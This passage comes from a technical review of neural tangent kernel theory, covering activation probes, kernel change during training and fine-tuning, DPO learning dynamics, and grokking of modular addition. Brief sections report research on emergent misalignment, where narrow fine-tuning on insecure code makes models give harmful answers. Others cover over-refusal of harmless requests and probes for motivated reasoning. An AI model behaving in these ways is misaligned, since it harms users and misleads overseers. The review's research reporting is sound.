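In the second column, the concept vectors came from question-answering examples and the test used more general examples. The RFM methods scored highest in every column, but their leads on FAVA and HaluEval-Wild are smaller than the reported uncertainty of four to six points. Beaglehole and colleagues also tested three language models on harmful requests, toxic messages and untruthful answers. A method using an RFM scored highest in seven of the nine comparisons, and purely linear methods scored highest in the other two, both on toxic messages. *Science* published a later version of the work in 2026 as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*.

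Other groups have found that the RFM has little or no advantage over linear probes. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer version of the RFM with a logistic probe whose penalty was tuned separately for each layer. Across six language models and six datasets, the tuned probe averaged 86.6 per cent at the best layer and the RFM 86.4 per cent. A logistic probe without tuning scored about three points less, so tuning mattered much more than the choice between the two methods. The tuned probe's directions also changed less when Gao and colleagues refitted it on a random subset of the examples.

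In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) looked for environmental, social and governance topics in sentences from company reports and news articles. Linear probes were more accurate than RFM concept vectors in all twelve combinations of model and topic. On social topics, the best score was 92.2 per cent for linear probes and 86.8 per cent for concept vectors. This tests the concept vectors, not the full method, because Hazenoot and colleagues averaged the vectors' scores over layers, while their linear probes learned how to combine the layers.

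RFMs may be more useful when a concept is not a single direction, because their predictors are nonlinear and AGOP can return several directions at once. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) uses them for this reason, as a nonlinear probe for motivated reasoning in language models. On the concepts in the published comparisons, though, a well-tuned linear probe performs about as well and takes less compute to train.

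A concept vector also differs from the eNTK eigenvectors in Lin's experiments on grammar because it comes from the gradients of the RFM, a separate model trained on the activations, rather than those of the language model. It shows which directions help predict the label, but the language model may not use those directions. Beaglehole and colleagues offer causal evidence for some concepts. When they added a vector for a programming language to the activations, the model rewrote a Python program in JavaScript. They consider it an open problem why directions that detect a concept also work for changing the output, since the directions suited to each task could in principle be quite different.

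### Important directions without the steps

AGOP is useful for interpretability mainly because people can often read it. For an image classifier, its diagonal is an image that is brightest at the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to recognise lipstick in photographs of faces, with 90.8 per cent accuracy, and found that AGOP highlighted the eyes. Accuracy fell by 27 points when they replaced the eyes in every test photograph with those of one person, but by less than 4 when they replaced the lips, which confirmed that the network was relying on an unsuitable shortcut.

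But very different functions can have the same AGOP. Adding 100 to every output leaves the AGOP unchanged, as Tansley and colleagues note. If x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the functions x₁x₂ and (x₁² − x₂²)/2 both have the identity matrix as their AGOP. The matrix shows that both inputs matter equally, but not whether the model multiplies them or subtracts one's square from the other's.

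The rest of an RFM's computation is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. This description is complete, but it has no intermediate steps to compare with a network's layers. The only transformation an RFM learns is a reweighting of the input directions, which cannot help when all of them matter equally. For example, when the target is the parity of all the bits in a string, the correct AGOP is the identity matrix, so even a perfect estimate would leave the kernel unchanged. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that their machines learn only the kind of features found in a network's first layer, and leave open which tasks need features from deeper layers.

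## Does the kernel stay fixed when real networks are trained and fine-tuned?

How much the tangent kernel changes during training determines which of these theories apply to real networks. Predicting a trained network from its starting kernel requires a kernel that hardly changes. Reconstructing the network from its final kernel allows the kernel to change, provided that it takes its final shape before most of the learning happens, as in silent alignment. For image networks trained from scratch, measurements rule out the first condition and cast doubt on the second. The kernel can stay much closer to fixed during fine-tuning, which starts from a model that already has useful features.

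### Early movement

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues tracked the eNTK of a 20-layer ResNet over 200 passes through CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured its movement by kernel distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between two Gram matrices, each read as a long list of numbers. Changing only the overall size of the kernel therefore doesn't affect the distance. The kernel of f(x) = abx quadruples during training, but its distance from the initial kernel is 0. The kernel of the two-input network f(x) = b(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), which turns towards the relevant input, moves by 0.13.

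The ResNet's kernel changed rapidly during the first two or three passes through the training data, then changed slowly at a roughly constant rate. Practitioners usually lower the learning rate partway through training, which could by itself make the kernel change more slowly. Fort and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment at a constant learning rate and found the same pattern.

The early phase of training also determined which solution the network reached. Fort and colleagues copied a network partway through training and trained the two copies on different random batches. When they copied it very early, the error rose along the straight line between the two final sets of weights, so the copies had ended up in separate regions. This rise almost disappeared when they copied the network after the first few passes through the data.

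To find out when the kernel becomes useful, they stopped ordinary training at a chosen point, replaced the network with its linearisation around the current weights, and finished training with that model. Switching after three or four passes through the training data gave at most a third of the error of switching at the start. Switching after 30 to 90 passes gave about the same error as ordinary training for all 200 passes. These results overstate what the kernel achieves on its own, because the linearised model starts with the partly trained network's outputs and therefore its accuracy.

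*Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) removed that advantage by taking only the kernel from the partly trained network and fitting it to the training data from scratch. The main task was telling dogs from horses in realistic computer-generated pictures. The fitted kernel's test error barely changed over the first 140 batches of the network's training, about half a pass through the data. It then fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes until the network had almost fitted its training data, after 32 passes.

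The slowdown that Fort and colleagues found and this steady improvement can describe the same curve. A straight line on logarithmic axes means that each doubling of training time cuts the error by the same proportion. Suppose the error is 20 per cent after one pass and each doubling cuts it by a fifth. It then falls by 4 percentage points during the second pass, but by only 0.1 points per pass between the sixteenth and the thirty-second. On ordinary axes, this looks like rapid learning that then almost stops. Vyas and colleagues conclude that there is no separate later phase in which the kernel improves more slowly. Their result is consistent with the measured kernel distances, but shows that the kernel was still improving long after the first few passes.

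### What a fixed kernel costs

Test error often falls in proportion to n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples, so extra data help more when β is larger. Vyas and colleagues estimated β for a convolutional network, for its eNTK at the start of training, and for the corresponding infinite-width kernel. The last column follows from their estimates.

| | β | data needed to halve the error |
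|---|---|---|
| eNTK at the start | 0.185 | 42 times as much |
| infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| trained network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |

A comparison at a single dataset size, such as Arora and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, cannot show this difference in rates. The set-up also favoured the kernels, because Vyas and colleagues scaled the networks so that the kernel would stay fixed at infinite width. The network's β was still 0.28 at both a quarter and 16 times the original width, and it was 0.26 with a tenth of the learning rate.

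As the network widened, the fixed kernel eventually described it better, but only as the network's test performance worsened. With 4,000 training images, test error first fell as the width grew, then rose towards the infinite-width kernel's. Huang and Yau's theory implies the same pattern.

The network's advantage seems to come from how its kernel changes during training. Vyas and colleagues trained a network on a set of images, extracted its final eNTK, and fitted that kernel to the same images. The fitted kernel was about as accurate as the network. This supports the hypothesis that regression with the final kernel approximates the trained network, at least in accuracy.

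A kernel learned from one dataset could not match networks trained on larger datasets. The kernel from a network trained on 16,000 images had an exponent β of only 0.103, and the one from 64,000 images had a β of 0.097. The second kernel was more accurate, but both improved less with extra data than the network did. Matching the network at every dataset size therefore requires retraining it at each size to obtain a new kernel. These experiments used two-class image problems, so the exact exponents may not carry over to other tasks.

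### Rankings survive better than quantities

A kernel that gives the wrong error may still rank tasks correctly by difficulty. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, tested this by relabelling the CIFAR-10 photographs. For each task, they chose one eigenfunction of a network's eNTK at initialisation and labelled each photograph by the eigenfunction's sign. They then trained several networks, and their linearisations, on each task.

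Both the networks and the linearised models became less accurate as the eigenvalue became smaller. The networks also took more steps to fit the harder tasks and moved further from their starting weights. The starting kernel therefore ranked the tasks correctly by difficulty, although the linearised models were considerably more accurate than the networks.

The networks did worse here because of how their kernels moved. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the kernel turned mostly along a single axis, which helped the network fit the training labels quickly but also led to overfitting on these tasks. When they used simple linear rules as targets and again ranked them with the kernel, the ranking was right, but the networks were more accurate than the linearisations. Kernel movement can therefore help or hurt depending on the task.

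Quantitative predictions have done worse, as with the training times that Karkada and colleagues measured for polynomials. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) tested three practical benefits that researchers had derived from the infinite-width theory.

One is faster training with natural gradient descent, a method that uses the local geometry of the problem as well as the slope of the loss. The theory guarantees this if the network's gradients stay nearly constant within a certain distance of the starting weights. Wenger and colleagues calculated a ratio that must be no more than ½ for the guarantee to apply. For a network with one hidden layer and only 16 training examples, the ratio still exceeded ½ at a width of ten million. For a ten-layer convolutional network trained on 400 photographs, it was many orders of magnitude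 too large. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method might still train these networks quickly, but the kernel theory would not explain why.

The kernel theory is also used in bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses an option and sees the reward only for that choice. The program has to balance trying uncertain options against repeating ones that have given high rewards. The theory gives a formula for how much weight to put on uncertainty. At practical widths, the formula gave so much weight that the program explored almost constantly and often performed no better than choosing at random. Increasing the width from 100 to 1,024 made no visible difference, while a small constant weight worked well.

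The third prediction is that wide networks forget less of an old task when they learn a new one, because their weights barely move. This was true of a network with one hidden layer trained on rotated handwritten digits. In deeper convolutional networks, extra width reduced forgetting only when Wenger and colleagues stopped training early, mainly because those networks had learned less to forget. When they trained the networks until they had learned each task well, forgetting did not decrease with width, and the weights still moved a long way.

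Depth partly explains why the kernel changes. Seleznova and Kutyniok study networks whose starting weights are at the boundary where gradients neither grow nor shrink from layer to layer, a common choice in practice. In these networks, the expected relative change in an input's kernel value during the first training step grows exponentially with the ratio of depth to width. With larger starting weights, it grows without limit as depth and width increase together. In their experiments, the kernel also developed high similarity between inputs of the same class during training, as it did in Guo and colleagues' networks.

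### Fine-tuning close to the pretrained answer

A pretrained model may need to change only a little to do a new task, and a fixed kernel is a good approximation when the new target is close to what the network already computes. For example, the network f(x) = abx with a = b has the kernel 2s·xx′, where s = ab is the slope. If pretraining raised the slope from 1 to 4 and fine-tuning raises it to 4.4, the kernel grows by only 10 per cent during fine-tuning. If fine-tuning has to raise the slope to 16, the kernel quadruples, as it did during pretraining.

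Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, prove that the kernel of a very wide language model can stay nearly fixed during fine-tuning. They consider prompts that turn a classification task into the kind of blank-filling the model was pretrained on. For example, a film review can be classified by adding "It was ___" and comparing the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". The theorem assumes that, before any fine-tuning, the model's error on the new task shrinks to zero as its width grows. Fine-tuning then makes such small corrections that the network stays close to its linearisation and its gradients barely change.

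They tested this on 14 language tasks with RoBERTa-base, a model with more than 100 million parameters that fills in missing words. For each task, they used five random training sets with 16 examples per class and five with 64. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with a kernel classifier that used the pretrained model's eNTK. The table gives average accuracy on four of the tasks, with 64 examples per class and plain stochastic gradient descent.

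| | fine-tuning | eNTK |
|---|---|---|
| positive or negative opinion (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| news topic (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |
| whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |

The kernel reached at least 90 per cent of the accuracy of fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, which was their criterion for solving a task. They also tested directly whether fine-tuning behaved like a kernel method. To pass, the linearised model had to achieve at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel's entries had to change by less than a set amount. Eight tasks passed both tests consistently.

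Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers. The thresholds are generous. A linearisation can miss almost half of the improvement and still pass, and the kernel's relative change can be as high as 2, meaning that an average entry changes by twice its own size. The eight successes therefore show that a fixed kernel is a useful approximation for these tasks, but not that the kernel stayed fixed.

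Fine-tuning consistently failed to behave like a kernel method on five tasks, including TREC and SNLI. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to unnatural prompts. The TREC prompt was only a colon, which gives the model little indication that it should name the question type. The SNLI prompt joined two sentences with "Maybe" when neither followed from the other, which produced ungrammatical text.

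A comparison with standard fine-tuning, which adds a new output layer instead of using a prompt, supports Malladi and colleagues' explanation. Without a prompt, the kernel fell up to 16 percentage points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3 points. But prompts do not explain all the results. The kernel did badly on SNLI, even though the model was already much better than chance before fine-tuning, and did well on RTE, another sentence-pair task, where the model started near chance. The theory would predict the opposite, and they describe the behaviour of such tasks as a mystery.

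Training settings matter too. On AG News, the kernel was nearly as accurate as fine-tuning with Adam, but the fine-tuned model did not behave like a kernel method. Malladi and colleagues suspect that a very small learning rate would have kept the model close to the kernel, while the rate that gave the best accuracy moved it further away. They also needed a different kernel for Adam, which they derived from the signs of the gradients. It describes only early training.

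Where the kernel describes fine-tuning, it helps explain why LoRA works. LoRA saves memory by training two narrow matrices whose product is added to each frozen weight matrix. One starts at zero and the other at random values, so the initial gradients are random projections of the gradients in full fine-tuning. Random projections roughly preserve inner products if they keep enough dimensions. Malladi and colleagues use this to prove that LoRA has nearly the same tangent kernel as full fine-tuning, and should therefore learn nearly the same function.

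### One update and its effect on another answer

Even if the kernel changes over a whole training run, its current value determines the effect of a single small update. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use this to follow fine-tuning one step at a time. Suppose a model takes a step on input x_u with correct answer y_u, and one wants to know how its answers to another input, x_o, change. With learning rate η, the changes in the log-probabilities are

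Δ log π(x_o) ≈ −η A(x_o) K(x_o, x_u) G(x_u, y_u),

with an error proportional to η². For the standard loss, G is the list of predicted probabilities for x_u minus the correct answer, which has probability 1. K is the eNTK of the scores that enter the softmax, and determines how far the correction carries over from x_u to x_o. A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the average change, weighted by the current probabilities.

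Suppose a digit classifier has three answers, 4, 9 and 0, and trains on a picture of a 4. It gives the three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so G is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1). The other picture shows a 9 that looks somewhat like a 4, and the model gives it probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. If ηK multiplies each entry by 0.5, the scores for the second picture change by (0.2, −0.15, −0.05). The weighted average of these changes is −0.07, and subtracting it gives log-probability changes of (0.27, −0.08, 0.02). The probability that the 9 is a 4 rises from 20 to about 26 per cent. If the similarity were a tenth as large, it would rise by only about half a percentage point.

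Ren and Sutherland found this pattern in a small convolutional network trained on MNIST. On average, the network gave 4s a noticeably higher probability of being 9s than of being most other digits, and vice versa. The same was true of 3s and 5s, and of 5s and 8s.

Adding up many such steps also requires assuming that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable. This is weaker than assuming a fixed kernel, because the kernel can grow or shrink as long as the examples that influence each other most early on continue to do so. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, tracked how strongly each digit influenced the others during training on MNIST and found this kind of relative stability.

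For a language model, an answer is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the probability of each token depends on those before it. Ren and Sutherland treat the prompt and the answer together as the input, so the same formula applies at each position, with contributions from every token of the training answer. K then measures similarity between whole answers in their contexts. Training on one answer should also raise the probability of similar answers, including those to other questions. Ren and Sutherland offer this as a hypothetical explanation for why fine-tuning can strengthen certain false statements, as when a model answers one question with a phrase or fact it learned for another.

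### How preference training lowers both answers

The best-known application of the formula is to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with a copy of the model from before DPO training. Several groups had noticed that the probabilities of both answers often fall. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. If the preferred answer falls from 4 to 2 per cent and the rejected one from 1 to 0.1 per cent, the loss still improves.

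Ren and Sutherland found that every answer they tracked became less likely during DPO, including variants of the preferred and rejected answers. They attribute this to what they call the squeezing effect, which occurs when training pushes down an answer the model was already unlikely to give.

In the simplest case, where ηK leaves G unchanged, pushing down an answer raises each answer's score by its current probability and also lowers the rejected answer's score by 1. The table shows the resulting probabilities for a model with four possible one-word answers.

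| | before | after rejecting D | after rejecting A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89% | 74% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% | 20% |
| C | 4% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Rejecting D lowers D's probability by less than one percentage point. But it also nearly halves the probabilities of B and C, which the update did not target, because the score of A, the most likely answer, rises much more than theirs. A gains almost all the probability that the other answers lose. Rejecting A instead makes all the other answers more likely.

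This contrast helps explain why DPO often works better with answers sampled from the model being trained. Such answers tend to be likely under that model, while rejected answers from people or other models may be very unlikely. The squeezing effect could also explain why a model sometimes repeats the same phrases after DPO, if its most likely output was already repetitive.

A full DPO step also pushes up the preferred answer. With one-word answers, the terms that depend on current probabilities cancel. If C is preferred and D rejected, C's score rises by 1, D's falls by 1, and C's probability increases from 4 to about 10 per cent. Squeezing alone therefore can't lower the preferred answer's probability in this simple case. Longer answers share a context only up to the first token where they differ. After that, the pushes come from different contexts, and how well they offset each other depends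 on the eNTK. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated with longer answers and leave a detailed analysis to later work.

Two of their experiments support the explanation. In the first, the fall in probabilities was worse when they fine-tuned the model for longer before DPO, as expected if longer training concentrates probability on fewer answers. In the second, they tried a counter-intuitive remedy and trained the model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before DPO. This gave the rejected answers a higher probability when DPO began to push them down. Reasonable answers then lost probability more slowly, the most likely output gained it more slowly, and the final model performed better.

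The tangent kernel accounts for only part of this success. Ren and Sutherland point out that squeezing occurs even in simple logistic regression, and the example above uses no information about the network's gradients. Squeezing follows from the softmax (A in the formula) and the direction of the update (G). The kernel, K, affects how an update spreads to other prompts and longer answers, but it is hard to calculate for a large model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, K has 2.5 billion entries for each pair of positions.

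*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the formula to study over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It considers only the first token of each answer and approximates the kernel to avoid running out of memory. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) uses the same approach for models that process images and text. It attributes unstable preference training to rejected answers that still produce large gradients after their probability has fallen almost to zero.

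Ren also extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and makes those that score below the group's average less likely. This can make correct answers less likely too, for example if they share some steps with a wrong one. Ren's remedy estimates how strongly each token in a wrong answer influences the correct answers, and avoids penalising the tokens where doing so would cause the most harm. It improved average scores on mathematics tests for several language models. This is better evidence than squeezing that similarity between examples is useful, because the method depends on telling harmful penalties from harmless ones.

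### Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. A tangent-kernel account based on Ren and Sutherland's formula might predict this effect. To test it, one would calculate the eNTK between the insecure code and harmful answers to other questions before fine-tuning, then check whether the questions with the highest similarities later produce the worst behaviour.

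No tangent-kernel account appears to have predicted which questions will produce bad answers. Two studies from 2026 do predict this, but neither uses gradients or a tangent kernel. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses the distance between the model's activations for a question and for the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also uses activations. Similarity of activations is only one of the two factors that Lin identified in a transformer's tangent kernel. The other is how similarly the outputs respond to changes. A direct test of the kernel account would need to check whether including this second factor improves the predictions.

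## Can a kernel account recover the algorithm for modular addition?

Claims that a kernel reveals what a network has learned are usually hard to check, because nobody knows what the network has learned. Modular addition is an exception. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number p, as on a clock face with p hours. Small networks learn it well, and researchers have worked out from their weights and activations how they compute the answer, so we can compare the known algorithm with what each kernel account finds.

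### Addition as rotation

The networks represent numbers as positions on a circle. For a chosen whole number k, called the frequency, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/p. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a full turn changes nothing, which takes care of the remainder. The score for each possible answer c is

Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

Take p = 5, a = 2 and b = 4. The sum is 6, so the right answer is 1. With the frequencies 1 and 2, the scores are:

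| answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| k = 2 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| total | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The waves all peak at the right answer and cancel elsewhere. The network has to produce waves in a + b, which is difficult because it receives a and b separately.

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that do this in a two-layer network whose hidden units square their input. Each unit has one frequency and receives cos u + cos v, where u is the angle for a plus a fixed shift, or phase, and v is the angle for b plus another. Squaring gives

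(cos u + cos v)² = 1 + ½ cos 2u + ½ cos 2v + cos(u + v) + cos(u − v).

Only the cos(u + v) term is useful. The unit's output weights form a cosine wave in c whose phase is the sum of the two input phases, so the useful terms from different units add up at the right answer. The other terms keep random phases and mostly cancel if there are enough units.

Gromov's solution uses every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2, and he reports that gradient descent finds approximately the same weights. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, say this did not match their own experience. But He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found a very similar solution in ReLU networks with 512 hidden units and p = 23. Cosine waves fitted the weights almost perfectly, each unit had a single frequency, and together the units covered all 11 frequencies.

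A transformer can do modular addition with far fewer frequencies. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that was trained with p = 113 and used only five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would score 1 and the next-best answer 0.998. With these five, weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than 2.6.

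### Why a fixed kernel favours wrong answers

These networks usually receive each number as a list of p entries, one of them 1 and the rest 0. The initial weights are drawn independently at random, so no number has a special role before training. In the infinite-width limit, the tangent kernel for two pairs (a, b) and (a′, b′) can therefore depend only on whether a = a′ and whether b = b′. For Gromov's network, leaving out a constant and an overall scale, the kernel's value is 4 if both match, 1 if one matches and 0 if neither does.

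This is a bad measure of similarity for addition, because two pairs that match in exactly one position never have the same sum. Suppose the training examples are 2 + 3 = 0 and 1 + 4 = 0, with p = 5. Each has similarity 4 with itself and 0 with the other, so kernel regression gives each a weight of ¼ towards the answer 0. The query 2 + 4 has similarity 1 with both, so kernel regression gives the wrong answer 0 a score of ½ and the right answer 1 a score of 0. This may be why networks that have only memorised their training pairs often have close to zero accuracy on new ones, below the 1/p expected from random guessing.

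Mohamadi and colleagues prove a general limit on kernel methods that perform equally well however the numbers are relabeled. Such a method must do as well, on average, on every shuffled version of the addition table as on the real one. As with sparse parities, a fixed kernel needs many examples to do well on so many possible targets. If the training set has fewer than Cp² of the p² pairs, where C is an unspecified constant, the expected squared error is at least half that of always predicting zero.

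A trained network can learn from fewer pairs than the kernel needs. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that about p^(5/3) pairs are enough, up to logarithmic factors, for a two-layer network that fits its training data by a wide margin relative to its largest weight. The fraction of the table this network needs roughly halves when p grows eightfold, whereas the kernel always needs at least a fraction C. They did not prove that training finds such a network, but in their experiments gradient descent with a tiny penalty on the largest weight found one.

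The kernel's bound is on squared error, while the network's is on the rate of wrong answers. A classifier can have a large squared error and still rank the right answer first every time, so the kernel's bound doesn't limit its accuracy. Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture a bound on accuracy but do not prove it. They also analyse a version of the task in which the network receives a, b and c and must indicate whether c is the sum of a and b modulo p. In this version both bounds are on squared error, and the gap is larger. The kernel still needs a constant fraction of all possible examples, but the network needs only about 1/p of them.

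Like the parity bound, this limit applies only to kernels chosen independently of the data. A network's eNTK after training, or a kernel reweighted by AGOP, can avoid it, so the remaining question is how training produces a better kernel.

### Leaving the lazy regime

Nanda and colleagues trained their transformer on 30 per cent of the possible pairs. It soon answered every training pair correctly. Its test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data, then rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

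Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, use the tangent kernel to explain the delay. They argue that the network first fits its training data in the lazy regime, with features that do not suit the task, and learns better features later. They expect grokking when the leading eigenvectors of the starting kernel match the target poorly, the dataset is large enough to make generalisation possible but not so large that training and test error fall together, and the network starts out lazy. Modular addition clearly meets the first condition.

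Kumar and colleagues' best evidence comes from rescaling the network's output to change how lazy its training is. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had used, a larger scale, which makes training lazier, lengthened the delay before the network generalized, and a small enough scale removed the delay. Kumar and colleagues also report a two-layer network that grokked modular addition without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) while its weights grew. This is a counterexample to earlier explanations, which attributed grokking to a gradual fall in the size of the weights.

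Mohamadi and colleagues measured the eNTK directly in a two-layer network and a one-layer transformer. It barely changed until the network had fitted its training data, and then changed a great deal. This fits the account well, but they measured the raw difference between the kernel matrices, which also increases when a kernel is only scaled up, so it is unclear how much of the later change was feature learning. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) adds a formal analysis in which training quickly reaches the lazy solution and then moves slowly towards the one that a feature-learning network would find.

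The main counterexample to explaining grokking as a switch from lazy to feature learning is a kernel machine that groks. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, trained a recursive feature machine, which alternates between kernel regression and reweighting its inputs by AGOP. It grokked modular addition, although it had no lazy phase and its features improved steadily from the first iterations. Most of the feature measurements in their neural networks also began to improve early. They conclude that such a switch cannot be a general explanation of grokking.

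That conclusion is right about the switch, but much of the account still holds. The recursive feature machine also fits its training data before it has useful features, and generalises only once the features have improved. The two sets of measurements on networks may also be compatible. Mallinar and colleagues used measures that ignore overall size, which can detect a small, early change of shape, while Mohamadi and colleagues used the raw difference, which later, larger changes would dominate.

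Another account describes grokking as competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one that achieves the same result with smaller weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that experiments confirmed two new effects this account predicted. One is ungrokking, in which a network that has grokked loses its ability to generalise when it continues training on a smaller dataset. The account relies on weight decay, and Nanda and colleagues found that their transformer did not grok without some form of regularisation. But Gromov's networks grokked under plain gradient descent, so weight decay is not necessary in general. Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay may speed up the departure from the lazy regime, but they do not offer a formula for how long the delay lasts.

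Explaining why grokking networks generalize late does not explain the algorithm they learn. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) compared networks that grokked modular addition with networks that learned it steadily, and found the same wave features in both.

### What the eNTK's eigenvectors match

Lin tested her eigenvector method on Gromov's architecture with p = 29 and 512 hidden units, using 70 per cent of the pairs for training. In the trained network, the eigenvalues dropped sharply after the 56th and again after the 112th, which suggests two blocks of 56 eigenvectors.

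The number 56 matches the number of waves in two quantities, since each quantity has a cosine and a sine at each of 14 frequencies, or 28 waves. The first block matched the waves in a and in b, and the second matched the waves in a + b and a − b. Lin scored each match by summing squared inner products, so a score of 28 means the block contains all the waves in a quantity. The first block scored 27.5 for waves in a, and the second scored 26.5 for waves in a + b. A random 56-dimensional subspace of the 841 possible dimensions should score about 1.9, and Lin's random control scored about 1.8.

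The first block is already there before training, so its alignment with the network's features is not evidence of learning. Lin attributes the block to a symmetry in the part of the kernel that comes from the first layer of weights. This part is zero unless two pairs share a number, and before training it has roughly the same value whichever number they share. Waves in a and in b are eigenvectors of any kernel with this symmetry, so the architecture and the list of possible inputs produce the first block without the labels.

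Lin suggests that one could perhaps have predicted the network's use of waves from the starting kernel, but that seems too strong. The starting kernel would be the same if the task were multiplication, or if someone had filled in the table at random. Its symmetry also holds for any reordering of the numbers, so it does not favour waves over other patterns in a.

Another problem is that the test includes all 14 frequencies, so the cosines and sines of a can be combined into any function of a that averages to zero. The first block's high score therefore shows only that its eigenvectors are made up of functions of a and functions of b. Likewise, the second block consists of functions of a + b and functions of a − b. The second block's result is still informative, because nothing in the starting kernel singles out addition. But a network that used a + b to look up the answer in a table, without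 using waves, could pass the same test.

The presence of a − b in the second block is more revealing. The right answer does not depend on a − b, so the labels alone cannot explain why it appears. Gromov's algorithm can, because squaring cos u + cos v produces cos(u − v) along with the useful term. The eNTK has captured this by-product of the mechanism, which the network cancels before it gives an answer.

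The second block, unlike the first, developed during training. Its match with the waves in a + b started low and rose smoothly, with the fastest rise at around the 75th pass through the data, when test accuracy began to rise from 0 to 100 per cent.

A transformer gives a stricter test because it uses waves at only a few frequencies, which cannot be combined to produce every function of a number. Lin trained one with p = 29 that used only frequencies 1 and 12, and calculated a separate kernel for each layer's weights. The table shows how well the leading eigenvectors matched the four waves at those frequencies (a perfect match is 4). In the rows for separate waves, each feature is the sum of a wave in *a* and the same wave in *b*.

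| weights | eigenvectors | best match | score |
|---|---|---|---|
| attention (value and output) | first five | separate waves in a and b | 3.86 |
| input to the feed-forward block | first five | separate waves in a and b | 3.89 |
| output of the feed-forward block | first five | separate waves in a and b | 3.90 |
| output of the feed-forward block | next four | waves in a + b | 3.94 |
| final layer | first five | waves in a + b | 3.97 |
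| final layer | next four | separate waves in a and b | 3.92 |

Random vectors scored between 0.10 and 0.16. The waves in a + b first appear at the output of the feed-forward block, which is good evidence that the network combines the two numbers in that block. In the final layer, the match with the waves in a + b again rose fastest around the time grokking began.

Four more runs gave weaker matches, apparently because some of those networks had not finished learning. In the final layer, a network with perfect test accuracy reached 99 per cent of the maximum match with the waves in a + b. The match was 80 per cent of the maximum at a test accuracy of 97 per cent, 71 per cent at 92 per cent, and 55 per cent at 67 per cent.

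The clearest matches are only partly due to the eNTK. Lin shows that, for any one output, the final layer's kernel is the inner product of the activations entering that layer. Its leading eigenvectors are therefore what principal component analysis would find in those activations without the usual step of subtracting the mean. The same is true of the feed-forward block's output weights, apart from a constant factor, so in both layers eNTK analysis is a way of analyzing activations.

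### A kernel machine that groks

Mallinar and colleagues trained a recursive feature machine with p = 61 and the kernel (xᵀMx′)². At the first iteration, M is the identity matrix, so the similarities are 4, 1 and 0, as in the earlier example. The machine fits its training data perfectly at every iteration, but its test accuracy stays near zero for about eight iterations before rising sharply to 100 per cent.

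The explanation lies in M, which has a row and a column for each value of a and each value of b. In the blocks that link values of a to values of b, M gradually becomes circulant, meaning that each row is a copy of the row above shifted by one place. An entry in such a block depends only on the difference between the two numbers it links. Call this function g, and leave out the other two blocks. For two pairs that share no number, the kernel is then

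(g(a − b′) + g(a′ − b))².

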